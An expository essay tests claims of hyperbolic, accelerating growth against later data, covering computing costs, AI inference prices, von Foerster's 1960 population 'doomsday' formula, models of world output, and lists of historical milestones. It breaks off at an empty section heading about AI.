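Most of this happened after the Second World War. Before 1945, the price of computing fell by an estimated 0.6% a year, with a standard error of 1%, so it may not have fallen at all. After 1945 it fell at a continuous rate of 45% a year, which halved it every 18 months. Nordhaus describes this change as the one major break in the trend. A statistical test dated the break to 1944, though neighbouring years fit nearly as well.

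His decade-by-decade estimates are less tidy. The table converts them into halving times.

| Period | Time for the price of computing to halve |
|---|---|
| before 1945 | about 115 years, or never |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |

On a hyperbola, each of these times would be shorter than the one before. Instead they lengthened for forty years after the war, dropped sharply around 1985 and then lengthened slightly. The acceleration in 1985 was statistically significant, so there is evidence for at least two breaks. On these figures the record looks more like a few jumps than a smooth curve. Nordhaus considers measurements from before 1945 subject to large errors, so the early rates should be read with some caution.

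*What Next?*, a 1999 essay on research goals in computing, divides a similar history into three periods of exponential growth. Performance per dollar doubled every seven years until 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after that. A forecaster who thought this growth was hyperbolic could have plotted the last two doubling times at the midpoints of their periods and drawn a straight line through them, which reaches zero in about 2009.

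So people fitting curves to similar histories have found either one break or two. The investor Steve Jurvetson warned Nagy and colleagues that people can support almost any story by choosing the segments to fit it. They had the program estimate the date of the break, which removes some of that freedom, but someone still has to choose the number of breaks. Nagy and colleagues expected the piecewise exponential to forecast badly because a model that allows two trends gives no grounds for ruling out a third.

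### What happened after the data ended

Nagy and colleagues also warned that fits to past data are unreliable guides to the future. They were already working on out-of-sample tests, which compare a fitted curve with data not used to fit it. Two decades of newer data are now available for such a test. The hyperbola predicts that doubling times kept shrinking over that period, while the piecewise exponential predicts that they stayed at their latest value.

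In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended Nordhaus's work to 2022. They combined standard speed tests with prices for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, and added a separate series for GPUs, the graphics processors that now do most AI work. Their published rates are changes in the base-10 logarithm, so a rate of 19.5 means a fall of 36% a year, not 19.5%.

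On average over four tests, the cost of CPU computing halved every 1.5 years from 2000 to 2005 and every 3.4 years from 2005 to 2015. From 2015 to 2022, the rate corresponded to a halving time of 21 years, largely because costs rose on one test. Without that test, the halving time for this last period is about 7.7 years, still five times as long as in 2000 to 2005. Costs fell about tenfold from 2005 to 2022, whereas they would have fallen about 2,000-fold if the earlier pace had continued.

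The cost of computing on GPUs fell faster, but its decline slowed too, from halving every 2.1 years before 2015 to halving every 3.7 years afterwards. The trend for all processors depends on how much of the world's computing has moved to GPUs, which nobody has measured well, so Coyle and Hampton tried several assumptions. If GPUs had reached only 5% of use by 2022, the combined cost was halving every 16 years after 2015. If they had reached 50%, it was halving every 3.6 years, almost the same pace as between 2005 and 2015. A slowdown after 2015 is therefore certain for each kind of chip but not for computing as a whole, while a slowdown after 2005 appears under every assumption.

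Prices also depend on how hard manufacturers compete. Chip prices fell unusually fast in the late 1990s and more slowly after 2001. *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress* (Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel, 2006) attributes part of both changes to shifts in profit margins. Some of the slowdown since 2005 may therefore come from comparing later years with an unusually fast period. Measures that don't use prices avoid this problem.

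The best known of these is the number of transistors on a chip. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that it would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. The rule became known as Moore's law. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 190 transistors per square millimetre, and Nvidia's P100 of 2016 had 25 million, so density doubled about every 2.6 years. Density has grown more slowly since then, although the number of transistors per processor still seems to follow Moore's law. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion transistors and the P100 has 15.3 billion, so the number doubled every 2.1 years. But Blackwell consists of two pieces of silicon joined together, and chipmakers' machines can't print a piece larger than about 858 square millimetres. Its density is therefore 121 million transistors per square millimetre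 or slightly more, which means that density doubled roughly every three and a half years between 2016 and 2024.

The Top500 list has ranked supercomputers on a standard test since 1993. The fastest machine performed 59.7 billion operations per second in June 1993, 33.9 quadrillion in June 2013 and 1.81 quintillion in November 2025. The top speed doubled about every year in the first two decades and has doubled every 2.2 years since. Splitting the series at June 2013 exaggerates the slowdown, because that month's leader was almost twice as fast as its predecessor, but moving the split back six months changes the figures only slightly. A more serious problem is that AI companies do not enter their largest data centres, so the list may no longer include the fastest machine.

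In storage, the result depends on whether the series follows one device, such as the hard disk, or the function of storing data. Standard 3.5-inch hard disks are all the same size, so their capacity measures bits per volume. The largest held 16.8 gigabytes in 1997, one terabyte in 2007 and 36 terabytes in early 2025. The doubling time rose from 1.6 years in the first period to 3.5 years in the second. But flash memory has overtaken disks. In late 2024 the manufacturer Solidigm announced a drive that holds 122.88 terabytes in about a quarter of a hard disk's volume. From the 2007 disk to this drive, storage density doubled every two years.

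| Series | Earlier doubling time | Later doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| CPU computing per dollar | 1.5 years (2000–2005) | 7.7 to 21 years (2015–2022) |
| GPU computing per dollar | 2.1 years (2006–2015) | 3.7 years (2015–2022) |
| Transistors per area | 2.6 years (1971–2016) | about 3.5 years (2016–2024) |
| Fastest listed supercomputer | 1.0 years (1993–2013) | 2.2 years (2013–2025) |
| Bits per volume, hard disks | 1.6 years (1997–2007) | 3.5 years (2007–2025) |
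| Bits per volume, any drive | 1.6 years (1997–2007) | 2.0 years (2007–2024) |

No doubling time in the table got shorter. The hyperbola failed this test, and so did a piecewise exponential that keeps its last rate. But all the series were still growing, most of them by at least 20% a year, so the slowdown doesn't show that a ceiling is near. Physical limits explain part of the slowdown. Processor clock speeds, for instance, stalled in the mid-2000s when chips became too hot.

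Total computing capacity gives the opposite impression. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, a doubling time of under nine months. Its capacity for running AI agents, which also depends on memory and on communication between chips, had grown 4.6-fold. But capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the computing power of the AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled, while the number of chips rose by about 65%. Performance per chip therefore rose by only about a fifth, and most of the growth came from shipping more chips. Capacity can keep growing faster for as long as buyers spend more each year, even if the technology does not improve any faster.

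### How far off a simple forecast usually is

Every forecast has some error, so a test needs a standard for how large an error counts against the curve. Researchers get one by hindcasting, which means fitting a curve to the data available at some past date, forecasting the following years and comparing the forecast with what happened.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested cost forecasts for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. Their model is a generalised Moore's law in which costs fall by a constant percentage on average, but each year's departure from that average shifts the path permanently. It predicts how large forecast errors should be at each distance into the future. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from only six years of data, and the errors grew with time much as the model predicts. But they had to allow for correlation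 between neighbouring years, because without it the model predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones.

In their data, for example, the price of transistors fell by 39% a year over 38 years, so the central forecast for the next ten years is a 148-fold fall. Their formula gives a 95% range from a 16-fold to a 1,400-fold fall, a factor of about 9.5 in each direction. Without the correlation, the factor would be only about 5.

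A hyperbola with L = −0.05 that starts at the same rate would produce a 315-fold fall in those ten years, well inside the exponential's range, even though its singularity is only 40 years away. Ten more years of data would usually be too few to choose between the two curves. The hyperbola's failure after 2005 is informative because it missed by so much and in the wrong direction, with costs falling more slowly than even the exponential predicts.

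Two more of Farmer and Lafond's results count against acceleration, at least over a few decades. First, progress fell slightly short of their constant-rate forecasts at long horizons, though the evidence for this is weak for forecasts of up to 11 years. If growth had been speeding up, progress would have tended to beat the forecasts. Second, forecast errors shrank as the window of past data grew from 4 years to 16. Under acceleration, older data would have been misleading, and a short recent window would have given the best forecasts. However, most of the 53 technologies are chemicals, and only a handful are computer hardware.

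Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used hindcasting to compare six laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, was the most accurate. Under this law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Moore's law, which depends only on time, was nearly as accurate.

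Wright's and Moore's laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially. Suppose that total production grows by 20% a year and each doubling cuts costs by 20%. Production then doubles every 3.8 years, and costs fall by 5.7% a year, a constant rate of decline like the one Moore's law predicts. Wright's law does slightly better partly because hindcasts usually use the true production figures, as *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) does explicitly, whereas a forecaster would have to predict production first.

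Nordhaus's law, one of the six, combines Moore's and Wright's. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The two causes it combines nearly always move together, so the fit could not separate their effects, and small errors in estimating each effect became large errors in the forecast. A good fit to past data does just as little to show that an accelerating curve will forecast well.

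Neither study's hindcasts included a hyperbola or a double exponential, so they show only that a constant rate is hard to beat among the simple laws they tested, over series mostly 10 to 40 years long. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) likewise describes exponential improvement in 73 measures across 28 areas of technology, at very different rates. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) argues that S-curves describe only short stretches of such records. Farmer and Lafond reconcile these findings with the acceleration since the nineteenth century by suggesting that Moore's law may be a good approximation only over 50 years or less.

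### The cost of a fixed AI score

The price of a given result from an AI system has been falling much faster than the price of hardware. To measure this, researchers choose a score on a test and track the lowest price of reaching it. That price can keep falling, whereas test scores cannot rise above 100%.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a fixed AI benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) puts the rate at about 13-fold, which halves the price every 3.2 months. If GPU computing per dollar is still improving as it did between 2015 and 2022, better hardware cuts the price by a factor of only about 1.2 a year. Nearly all the rest of the decline must then come from better software, smaller models that match older large ones, and lower profit margins.

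Individual cases vary widely. In Epoch AI's example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, whereas a rate of 13-fold a year would give about 47-fold in 18 months. *The Price of Progress* cites earlier work that found annual falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

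The method of fitting can matter even more than the test. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* applies three kinds of regression to the same results from a coding test. Ordinary regression attributes all the error to cost, inverse regression attributes it all to the other variable, and orthogonal regression divides it between them. They give halving times of 2.43, 1.03 and 1.41 months respectively, equivalent to costs falling about 30-fold, 3,200-fold and 370-fold over a year.

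The increase from "five- to tenfold" in 2025 to "13-fold" in 2026 therefore does not show acceleration, because the estimates come from different tests and methods. Testing for a shrinking halving time would require the same test, score and regression in several successive periods. Most AI tests are useful for only two or three years before the best models approach the maximum score, which leaves few periods to compare.

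## World population and output: a hyperbola tested by later data

World population has a far longer record than any AI test. In 1960, researchers fitted a hyperbola to it and published the date on which the curve would reach infinity, Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed. About 8.3 billion people were alive that day, and the population was growing by less than 1% a year, down from a peak of about 2.1% in the late 1960s.

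### The doomsday formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, used 24 estimates of world population, the earliest from around the time of Christ. Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth, which leads to an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues, who worked in a department of electrical engineering, thought the reverse might hold for a species that communicates. People form coalitions, until humanity as a whole resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition might play better, so the growth rate would rise with the population. Their best fit was

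N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is so close to one, the percentage growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population. In any year the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, and the doubling time is about half the number of years left. The formula typically missed the 24 estimates by about 7%.

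The paper gives the date a margin of 5.5 years either way. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says the exact day was a joke because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Cohen also says that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the formula, but the paper ends by discussing how a society might hold its population steady with a "peoplo-stat", which would have meant cutting the 1960 birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation*, argues for this reason that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960.

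The three engineers' formula was a serious description of nearly 2,000 years of data, although the date it predicted was wrong. Anyone who wants to extend a hyperbola can learn from how the formula failed.

### When the failure became visible

The table compares the formula with what happened. The formula's figures follow from its published constants.

| Decade | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, real | Population at end, formula | Population at end, real |
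|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 1970–1980 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 1980–1990 | 2.4% | 1.8% | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 1990–2000 | 3.2% | 1.5% | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2000–2010 | 4.7% | 1.3% | 11.2 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2010–2020 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 28.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

For mid-2023 the formula gives 54 billion people, when there were 8.06 billion.

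Judged only by population size, the formula seemed reliable for more than thirty years. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993. Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. Umpleby published an article in *Science* in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which he lists in *Papers on World Population*.

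The title was correct, but by then population was growing at about 1.8% a year and the formula required 2.5%. Population was still ahead because it had started the 1960s somewhat above the formula and then grown faster than the formula for a decade, and that lead took a long time to disappear. The change was visible earlier in the growth rate. In the 1970s the real rate happened to equal the formula's, but it was falling while the formula's was rising. A careful reader in 1980 would have had reason to doubt the formula, and by 1990 the case against it was fairly clear. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) likewise dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s. Doubling times had stopped shrinking in the 1960s, almost as soon as the paper came out, but at that point nobody could have told a lasting change from a short pause.

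A reader in 1960 could also have calculated, without new data, a date by which the hyperbola would have to fail. The formula requires growth of 4% a year by 2002, and hardly any country has kept that up through births alone. By the end of 2025 it requires the population to double every six months, less time than a pregnancy takes. The hyperbola therefore had to fail at least 25 years before its singularity. The same check works for other indicators whose maximum possible growth rate is known.

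### A date that kept moving

Von Foerster and his colleagues were impressed that the estimated date became more precise as data accumulated. They calculated that someone could have predicted it to within 300 years using the evidence available in Charlemagne's time, 110 years under Elizabeth I, 30 under Napoleon and about 10 in 1960. But the time left also shrank, from about 1,200 years to 67, so the error stayed between roughly a seventh and a quarter of the time left. The errors also assume that the fitted curve is correct, so they show how precisely the date can be estimated if growth is hyperbolic, but not whether growth is hyperbolic.

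A simple calculation shows whether the predicted date of a singularity is changing. On a hyperbola with e = 1, the number of years left is 1 divided by the growth rate. Growth of 2.0% a year in the 1960s implies a singularity 50 years after the middle of that decade, in about 2015. The 1.8% growth of the 1980s implies about 2040, and the 1.2% of the 2010s about 2100. The date would stay the same if growth were hyperbolic, and would move one year later each year if growth were exponential. Between 1985 and 2015 it moved about 60 years later in only 30 years, so growth was slower than exponential.

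Researchers who keep refitting the curve can miss this, because each refit replaces the old forecast with one that has a new singularity date. *Hominid evolution* (2010) moved the singularity to about 2040 and stated that no significant deviation from the formula was clearly observable yet. But the new curve gives 8.0 billion people for 2010, when there were 7.0 billion, and growth of 3.3% a year, nearly three times the real rate. Johansen and Sornette got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 for their assumed dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. Those fits imply that population should have been growing in 2020 by 8.8%, 5.1% or 3.8% a year, and even the lowest of these is about four times the real rate.

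*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) plots 1/N against time to show the departure from hyperbolic growth. If growth is hyperbolic with e = 1, 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. The data from about 1800 to 2000 lie close to such a line, which would reach zero in 2030. After 2000 the data bend away from it.

Yakovenko then replaces the singularity with a smooth peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. By November 2026 the population had already passed that figure, and it was growing almost three times as fast as his curve predicts. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier proposed that the yearly increase would peak in 2007 and the population would then level off, but the actual increase had peaked around 1989. Willms fitted a generalised logistic curve with five free parameters, and *Models of the World human population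 growth* (2009) reviews several other curves that follow the hyperbola until 1960 and bend afterwards. None of these endings follows from the hyperbola, so each is a new forecast that can be judged only by data from the few decades since growth began to slow.

### More people, more ideas, more people

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered the best-known explanation for the long acceleration. He assumed that each person has the same small chance of producing a useful idea and that ideas spread to everyone, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people. He also assumed that people have more surviving children whenever output per head rises above subsistence. The population then grows until output per head falls back to subsistence, so in the long run it grows in step with technology. Together these assumptions make the population's percentage growth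 rate proportional to its size, which produces the hyperbola with e = 1.

Kremer supported this account by comparing regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. Larger landmasses, which would have had larger early populations, were more densely populated by about 1500. This is better evidence than another fitted curve, though it comes from only a handful of regions. His first assumption is crude, because much of the world's invention came from particular places at particular times, such as ancient Greece, Song China and England during the Industrial Revolution, while large populations elsewhere contributed little.

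A good fit cannot confirm the mechanism either, because other mechanisms lead to the same equation. Von Foerster attributed the growth to coalitions, while Bellina and colleagues derive the hyperbola by assuming that growth is proportional to the number of possible pairs of people and ignoring deaths. They also show that the singularity appears only in the continuous version of their model. If the population changes in discrete steps, it still grows explosively but stays finite at every date.

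How the hyperbola failed is better evidence about the mechanism than how well it had fit. It failed because the world went through the demographic transition, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates fell first, thanks to medicine, sanitation and better food, so population surged and in the 1960s grew faster than the formula predicted. Then birth rates fell too. Harvests had not collapsed and invention had not stopped, but families no longer had more children as they grew richer, which broke the link from output to people in Kremer's loop.

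In a forum discussion of *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, one commenter says that Kremer's rule fits the data until perhaps two centuries ago, and that Kremer then adjusted his model for the change. The commenter sees no need to ask why the rule stopped fitting, since models of early growth always stop working at some point. But the reason matters a good deal here, because acceleration would be over if good ideas had run out, whereas a loop that lacks only a growing supply of researchers could start again if they came from somewhere else.

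Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the demographic transition to reconcile the accelerating growth of world output over 10,000 years with the constant growth of income per head in the leading countries over the last 150. Growth could feed on itself only while extra output led to extra people, which stopped with the transition. Davidson adds in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that, in the most plausible models, each new idea takes more effort than the last. Population must then grow exponentially just to keep growth steady, so it is no surprise that growth has not sped up since 1880.

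### The same test for world output

Total output is population multiplied by output per head. For most of history nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, so output and population grew together. Once output per head began to rise as well, total output could follow a steeper curve.

Andrey Korotayev and his colleagues fitted world output from the year 1 to 1973 with a constant divided by the square of the time left before a singularity, the date when the curve becomes infinite, which they put in July 2005. The square follows if population grows hyperbolically and output per head rises in proportion to population, because total output then rises with population squared. The curve implies growth of about 4.7% a year from 1950 to 1973, close to the actual 4.9%, but it begins to fail at almost exactly the point where the fitted data stop. From 1973 to 2001 it implies 14% a year, while actual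 growth was about 3%.

Johansen and Sornette estimated a common singularity for population and output in 2052, give or take ten years. They knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, about 80 years before that date, and they took the slowdown as a sign that the transition to a new regime had already begun. This makes their claim compatible with slower growth but very hard to test, because few observations would count against a change of regime that can begin 80 years early and lead to almost anything.

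Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, built a model in which the growth rate of world output depends on a power of output itself, and random shocks push output up or down at every moment. A century of favourable shocks therefore makes the economy larger and speeds up growth in later centuries. The model gives a range of outcomes for each date, so Roodman could work out how surprising each observation was. After fitting the model to data since 10,000 BCE, he found that most observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions. The exponent was about 0.55, so an economy ten times as large grows about three and a half times as fast. In the median run, output goes to infinity in 2047.

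Growth since 1970 fits Roodman's model badly. World output has grown roughly fivefold, so with an exponent of 0.55 its growth rate should have risen about 2.4-fold, but it fell from about 5% a year to about 3%. One slow half-century does not refute a model that allows for random variation, but the demographic transition suggests that chance played little part in the slowdown. The size of the economy is the only variable in Roodman's equation, so it cannot represent a world in which output keeps rising while families stay small. The 2047 date therefore depends on the assumption that the old feedback between output and population still operates. Roodman treats the model's tendency to explode as a sign that the human trajectory is unstable, not as a forecast.

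### One curve or a few jumps

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, questioned in 2020 whether growth had been hyperbolic over the past ten thousand years. In his view, most of the evidence for that pattern comes from a few industrial centuries. World population figures from before 1800 are guesses for most regions. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. Garfinkel used only the data up to 1700 to estimate how the growth rate depends on population, and found an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, the value for exponential growth.

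He also thinks growth worked differently in different eras. Foragers could hardly accumulate capital. Farmers increased their total wealth by clearing land, spreading crops and breeding animals. Industrial economies have fossil fuels, organised research, and financial and legal institutions that earlier societies lacked. Radiocarbon dates, which archaeologists use as a rough proxy for population, suggest separate surges in different regions as intensive farming began, although Garfinkel is unsure how far to trust them. The rise between 1500 and 1800 may also owe much to a single event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas.

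In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson offered the neatest alternative, describing history as a sequence of exponential eras. In his account, output doubled roughly every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers, and every 15 years since industrialisation. Garfinkel thinks it more likely that growth within the earlier eras was irregular, with a rough upper limit on how fast each kind of economy could expand.

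Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong thing, because any exponent above zero produces a singularity, so data that reject an exponent of one do not reject acceleration. Garfinkel's range excludes one, the value that von Foerster and Kremer found, but includes smaller positive exponents. Roodman also objected that calling a fit good or bad means little without specifying how the errors behave, because any curve fits if the errors can take any form. Kremer had at least checked his errors for independence. But Roodman accepted that acceleration may come in episodes. His own model, fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a 10% probability that output in 1820 would be as high as it actually was.

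The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that growth must have sped up well before industrialization. If output grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same rate would have produced about 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. In the figures Yakovenko uses, the population was 4.5 million in 10,000 BCE. By the year 0 it was perhaps 200 million, about 45 times as large. No plausible error in the earliest figure could explain the difference. But Christiano also recognized that the argument depends heavily on the estimate for the year 0. If output only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which is much closer to 45-fold. A twofold error in the year 0 estimate could therefore remove most of the evidence that growth accelerated in farming societies.

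Modern estimates show roughly how large such errors are. The 1960 formula yields 95 million people for the year 1, while most estimates today are between 170 and 300 million. For 10,000 BCE it yields 16 million, more than three times Yakovenko's figure. Population must therefore have grown faster than the formula before the year 1 and more slowly for some centuries after it. Nielsen, a firm believer in hyperbolas, needs three separate ones in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015), covering 10,000 to 500 BCE, 500 to 1200 CE and 1400 to 1950 CE, with transitions between them. Yakovenko finds exponential growth until about 3000 BCE, a slow acceleration after that, and a fourfold jump in the speed of growth around 1700. Nielsen denies that population ever stagnated and then took off, but neither Nielsen nor Yakovenko finds a single curve for the whole record.

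Christiano also argued that a model with several eras requires a start date and growth rate for each one, and that many changes happening at different times would blend into a smooth curve anyway. This is a reasonable argument for starting with the hyperbola, but it cannot make up for poor data. The evidence that growth is much faster now than 10,000 years ago is overwhelming. Whether it sped up smoothly or in two or three jumps remains open, as it does for computing hardware.

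Reading the history as a sequence of eras also leaves room for much faster growth. Hanson extrapolated from the earlier jumps and concluded that another one might well come within a century and bring doubling times of days or weeks. Two or three past jumps are a very small sample for such a forecast, but they do show that rejecting the hyperbola is no reason to expect 3% growth for ever. Christiano concluded "maybe, maybe not" from economic history about whether growth will soon accelerate again.

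### From people to machines

Some writers accept that the population hyperbola is over and argue that the acceleration has moved elsewhere. Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* places it in information and innovation. Better technology makes it easier to develop and share the next idea, and extrapolating that feedback gives a singularity around 2040. Heylighen's most striking example is the speed of long-distance communication, which rose from about 0.03 bits per second for a letter on horseback to 3 for the telegraph and billions for optical fibre. This is a huge acceleration, but it does not show that the feedback exists. Faster communication would also have to produce more innovation, and that innovation would have to grow at a rising percentage rate.

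Alexander (2019), in *1960*, gives a version that is easier to test. Growth used to accelerate because more output supported more people, who produced more ideas. AI could turn money directly into researchers, restoring the link that the demographic transition broke. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* suggests instead that AI may avoid a singularity, as population did. That comparison is weak because population growth slowed when people chose smaller families, and buyers of computer chips face no such choice. Limits on money, electricity and manufacturing may or may not hold them back.

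World output would be a slow way to settle the matter. Suppose the loop closed today, with output growing at 3% a year and Roodman's exponent of 0.55. The singularity would be about 60 years away, and after ten years growth would have risen only to about 3.6%. Output growth often varies by more than 0.6 percentage points from one year to the next. A full decade above 5%, the pace of the 1950s and 1960s, would be strong evidence that acceleration had resumed, but it would come late.

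The links in the loop should show a change sooner. The first to check is whether AI earns enough income to pay for the next, larger supply of machine labour. While investors pay for most of that supply, rapid growth in computing capacity reflects their expectations and is weak evidence of a loop. Another is whether research speeds up as the number of machine researchers grows. If their number grows tenfold and the percentage rate of progress stays the same for several years, machine research is not following the hyperbolic pattern. If the rate rises each time their number does, a reader can repeat the calculation that exposed the flaw in the population formula and see whether the implied date stays the same.

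## Counting historical milestones: one list, two opposite conclusions

The broadest claims about accelerating change start from lists of the most important events since the first stars formed, which are looser evidence than population or output. Two such lists give hyperbolas that reach infinity in 2027 and 2029, close to the date von Foerster and his colleagues found for population. Yet Modis, who compiled one of the lists, concludes from it that change is about to slow down.

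### From a list to a curve

The person compiling a list of milestones chooses the events, dates them and measures the gap between each one and the next. They use the inverse of each gap as the rate of change. If 50 years separate two milestones, the rate is 1/50, or 0.02 milestones a year. They then fit a curve to these rates.

The list Modis published in 2002 has 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. Most of them are averages of several events that lie close together in his thirteen sources, one of which was Modis himself, according to *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* (Culpepper, 2015). The Moscow physicist Alexander Panov drew up a separate list of what he calls biospheric revolutions. *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (Panov, 2005) gives the English version, which has 19 entries, and a Russian version adds the collapse of the Communist bloc in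 1991.

| Event | Modis's date | Panov's date |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | 4 billion years ago |
| Cambrian explosion of animal life | 430 million years ago | 570 million years ago |
| Extinction of the dinosaurs | 55 million years ago | 66 million years ago |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million years ago | 1.5 to 2 million years ago |
| Agriculture | 11,000 years ago | 9,000 to 12,000 years ago |
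| Printing | about 1460 | 1500 |
| Steam power | about 1775 | 1830 |
| Transistor, nuclear energy (Modis); information economy (Panov) | 1950 | 1950 |
| Internet | 1995 | not listed |

Kurzweil reprinted Modis's milestones in 2005 in support of his law of accelerating returns, which holds that technology speeds up because each generation of tools helps to build the next. He called the pattern exponential but did not fit a curve to it. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, did, and found that an exponential explains only 28% of the variation in the rates, while a hyperbola explains 99.9%. With t as the calendar year, his formulas are

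milestones per year = 2.054/(2029 − t) for Modis's list, and

milestones per year = 1.886/(2027 − t) for Panov's.

In 1829, 200 years before the first singularity in 2029, the rate is 2.054/200 milestones per year, or one every 97 years. In the year 29 it is one about every 970 years, and in 2000 one every 14 years. Each gap is therefore about half of the time left until 2029. Starting from the internet in 1995, the formula puts the next milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026.

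Korotayev had serious doubts about how both men chose and dated their events. He changed his mind because the lists share only one entry with the same name and date, the origin of life, and the compilers used no source in common, yet the formulas came out almost identical. He reads the singularity date, around 2029, as a sign that acceleration is giving way to a long slowdown, and does not expect technology to speed up by orders of magnitude then. His reason is that population stopped following its hyperbola decades before the singularity, and he thinks the milestones have probably done the same. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* also describes a hyperbolic past without predicting that the pattern will continue.

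Panov is also cautious, and warns against using his formula for serious predictions about the far future. In his fit, each phase of history is about 2.67 times shorter than the one before, and the length of a phase reaches zero in 2004, give or take 15 years. He takes this to mean that a four-billion-year cycle is ending. *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* (Nazaretyan, 2017) goes further and extrapolates the acceleration to a turning point for the whole planet near the middle of this century.

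### The same list as half an S-curve

Modis starts from the same gaps between milestones. He assumes that each milestone added complexity in proportion to its importance divided by the time until the next. He also assumes that all the milestones are about equally important, so his measure of complexity is effectively the rate of change.

The difference is that Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, plots the rates against the number of the milestone, from 1 to 28, because on a calendar axis nearly all of them would crowd at the right-hand edge. He fits two curves. One is exponential, so the rate grows by a constant factor from each milestone to the next. In calendar time that is a hyperbola, since gaps that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite total. The other is logistic and has reached 50.1% of its ceiling at the last milestone.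 If the logistic curve is right, change is at its fastest now and the gaps will lengthen again.

| Milestone | Logistic forecast | Runaway forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

Modis argues that events have already ruled out the runaway curve. It required five new milestones by 2021, and in his judgement none came, at least none on the scale of the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. This is a fair objection to the curve he fitted, whose shrinking gaps leave room for infinitely many milestones before the end of 2021, but it is weaker against other hyperbolas fitted to the same list. Korotayev's formula predicts two milestones by 2021. Bellina and colleagues, whose model of recombined inventions reproduces the same rates, don't expect the next one until 2045, but they counted Modis's dates back from 2020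 instead of 2000, and correcting this moves their forecast to 2025. The runaway reading can thus put the next milestone anywhere from 2009 to 2025, while the logistic puts it in 2033, so a single big event in the late 2020s would do little to show which is right.

The evidence for the logistic curve, and so for a ceiling on the world's complexity, is also weak because it depends on leaving out one invention. Modis finds that his two curves fit the data about equally well except at the latest point, the 45-year gap between the 1950 milestone and the internet, where the runaway curve implies a gap of about 29 years. If he had counted the microprocessor of 1971 as a milestone, the gap would have split into 21 and 24 years, and the sign of a slowdown would have disappeared.

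Modis's record of predicting other ceilings is mixed. In 2012 he expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of the population within ten years. By 2022 it had passed 60%.

### Would AI count?

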